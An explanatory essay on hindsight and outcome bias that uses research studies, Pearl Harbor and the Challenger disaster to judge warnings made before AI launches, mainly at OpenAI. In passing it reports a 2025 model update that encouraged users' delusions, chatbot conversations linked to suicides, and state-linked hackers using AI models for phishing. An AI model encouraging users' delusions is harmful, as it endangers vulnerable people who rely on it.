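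Knowing the outcome also changes people's memories. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A former employee who says she always knew a launch would go wrong may be making the same honest mistake. People also confuse where they learned something, which may be why Sutskever accused Altman over a safety review and later realised he had only thought he knew about it.

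Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied how people judge a decision when they know the odds. Twenty students read about a man with chest pain whose doctor chose a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had made the same choice with the same information. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that the outcome should not count, but it had affected those seven students' ratings.

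The original experiment had only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and found a larger effect. Each person saw only one version of the story, so nobody could match their rating to one they had given the other version.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. A disaster after an AI launch is therefore some reason to suspect that the company saw signs of trouble beforehand, and a good reason to investigate. But once readers have the emails and test results from before the launch, the disaster is no further evidence of whether the executive decided well.

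A study of flood precautions comes closest to a dispute over a launch decision. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, told 76 Stanford students about a city with a new drawbridge. Hiring someone to operate it through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage, so it was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Some students considered the evidence as members of a planning committee before any flood, and 24% of them chose to hire the operator. The others considered nearly the same evidence as jurors after a flood. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known beforehand, but 57% held the city liable for not hiring the operator.

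An extra month of testing is the same kind of precaution, and most people who argue about whether OpenAI should have taken it already know the outcome, as the jurors did. The study is limited because the students decided alone, and a trial may encourage blame more than a committee meeting does.

### How strong the effect is, and what reduces it

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means roughly 65% of people who know an outcome will rate it as more foreseeable than the average person who doesn't know it. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and called the effect small. Both found unusually large effects in studies that used trivia questions, so the average may overstate the effect on judgments of real launches.

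Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's web page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found the bias and two later studies that did not. The research suggests that readers should lower their estimate of how foreseeable a failure was, perhaps by ten percentage points, but it doesn't justify concluding that nobody could have foreseen it.

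Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. In one version of the flood trial, the judge reminded students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. Of those students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no reminder. Kamin and Rachlinski also cite earlier studies in which rewarding people for unbiased answers or asking them to try harder made no difference.

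Making people give reasons for an outcome that did not happen works better. *Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), describes an experiment in which doctors learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Doctors who had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right showed less bias, but still some. Two or three alternatives work best, because people who struggle to think of a tenth may decide that the real outcome was inevitable. Guilbault and colleagues did not find a smaller effect in studies that tried to reduce the bias, but their average probably mixes methods that work with methods that don't. Expertise does not reliably protect people from hindsight bias.

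A reader of a story about a failed launch could try this by writing down two reasons the problem in the warning might not have happened. In the invented voice feature case, for instance, the engineer's fix might have worked.

Roese and Vohs also report that people who controlled a situation that went badly tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would. After a bad launch, the executive who approved it may therefore sincerely understate how foreseeable the problem was, while a researcher who had no vote may sincerely overstate it.

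### Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff wrote in *Hindsight bias* that his first experiments owed much to Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Wohlstetter, a historian, asked why the Japanese attack of December 7, 1941, surprised the United States even though its codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages.

Some of the warnings before the attack on Pearl Harbor look unmistakable now but did not at the time. In January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack there, but naval intelligence did not believe it. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in each of five areas of the harbour, but Japan was also asking its agents about ships in other ports. In late November, Washington sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, a war warning that listed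 the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets but did not mention Hawaii.

Wohlstetter argued that the true signals of the attack on Pearl Harbor were hard to pick out from the false and irrelevant ones around them, which she called noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. Someone who later collects the messages about Pearl Harbor from the files has already removed the noise. Reporters and lawyers do the same when they search a company's archive for messages about the fault that later caused harm.

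### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets on an unusually cold morning. A presidential commission learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before, and that managers had gone ahead. It also learned that NASA had imposed a launch restriction because of damage to the seals, then repeatedly waived it.

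The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find that NASA managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she describes abandoning this explanation after reading the documents in the order they were written. A waiver was a formal procedure with its own reviews, so managers who issued one were following the rules, even though "waived" sounds as if they had ignored one. Each time a flight came back safely with damaged seals, both engineers and managers judged the risk acceptable, which made it easier to accept slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

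The engineers' argument on the night before the launch was also less conclusive than it seems now. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, after which they had found serious damage. But hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, and managers could point to that flight as evidence that cold was not the cause.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, and Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the company's approval, both rejected the idea that the warning was unclear. The engineers had advised against the launch, and their managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it. Edward Tufte wrote in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the original advice was Thiokol's only recommendation against a launch in 12 years, so NASA could not have mistaken it for a routine complaint.

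Vaughan's account is more convincing than the critics' about the years in which NASA kept flying with damaged seals, but less convincing about the last night. By then, the people who knew the seals best had specifically advised against that launch. The commission found that the senior NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the objection, which managers below them had set aside.

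### Remarks and resignations

Testers' remarks can seem more definite after a launch fails, as happened in later accounts of OpenAI's April 2025 update. A vague remark is weak evidence if it is just as common before successful launches. In an invented example, a company makes 40 launches, and 5 go badly. A tester says the model "feels off" before 4 of the 5 bad launches and 28 of the 35 good ones. Someone who heard the remark beforehand should have put the chance of trouble at 12.5%, the same as for any launch. But an investigator who starts from a bad launch will find the remark four times out of five, and it will look like foresight. If testers had written "it encourages users' delusions" before 2 of the bad launches and 1 of the good ones, that note would have justified putting the chance of trouble at 67%.

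People can also remember a resignation as a prediction. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that the company should put much more effort into security, monitoring, societal impact and several other subjects. A reader in late 2026 can connect this list to the attack on Hugging Face or to the lawsuits over users' suicides, but Leike predicted neither, and his list would have fitted many other failures just as well.

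### Two warnings with a deadline

A warning is easier to judge if it includes a deadline. In February 2023 BlackBerry, which sells security software, published a survey of 1,500 IT decision-makers in which 51% expected that a successful cyberattack would be credited to ChatGPT within a year. A year later, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to several governments had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research and drafting phishing emails. Microsoft said it had not identified any significant attacks using the models it was monitoring.

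Both companies had a reason to play down misuse, but they would have had trouble hiding an attack publicly blamed on ChatGPT. The attack on Hugging Face came more than two years after the deadline. So the people BlackBerry surveyed were wrong about ChatGPT in the year they named.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made a more accurate forecast. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, he wrote in *Wired* that 2023 might well bring the first death caused by a chatbot. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow said he would still be alive without the chatbot. Marcus's forecast was easier to fulfil because it covered released chatbots in general rather than one model. He had also written that it would be hard to prove a chatbot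 had caused a death, as it was in this case.

Companies can also warn of harms that don't happen. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model, fearing people would use it to produce misleading text on a large scale. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

### A test for old warnings

An executive accused of ignoring a warning is sometimes right that it only looks obvious in hindsight, but hindsight cannot change the wording of a memo sent before the event. Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering in July 1985 that a failure of the seals would be "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. That was clearly a warning, even to a reader who doesn't know what happened six months later.

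Four questions help to separate a real warning from one that only looks like a warning afterwards:

1. What exactly did the person write or say at the time?
2. Who received it?
3. Did they receive it before the event, with enough time to act?
4. How many similar warnings came to nothing?

Boisjoly's memo asked Thiokol to make fixing the joint its top priority because the joint could fail on some flight. He did not write that the next flight would fail. Five more shuttles flew safely between the memo and the Challenger disaster, and someone counting them might have thought him wrong each time, but those flights did little to refute his warning.

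| Warning | What it said | Who received it | Similar warnings that came to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol engineers, the night before the Challenger launch | Do not launch below 53°F | Managers at Thiokol and NASA, but not the officials who gave final approval | None in 12 years, if Tufte is right |
| Leike's posts, May 2024 | OpenAI was neglecting a long list of subjects | The public | Impossible to count, since he predicted no particular event |
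| Testers, before the April 2025 update | The model felt slightly off | The people deciding on the release | Unknown, but probably many |
| Two OpenAI employees, months before the July 2026 attack | OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | Top executives | Unknown |

The two employees' emails do well on the first three questions, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as hindsight. Outsiders cannot answer the fourth, because the *New York Times* described only those emails, and executives may have received dozens of others about dangers that never materialised. OpenAI could search its archive for such emails and publish the number.
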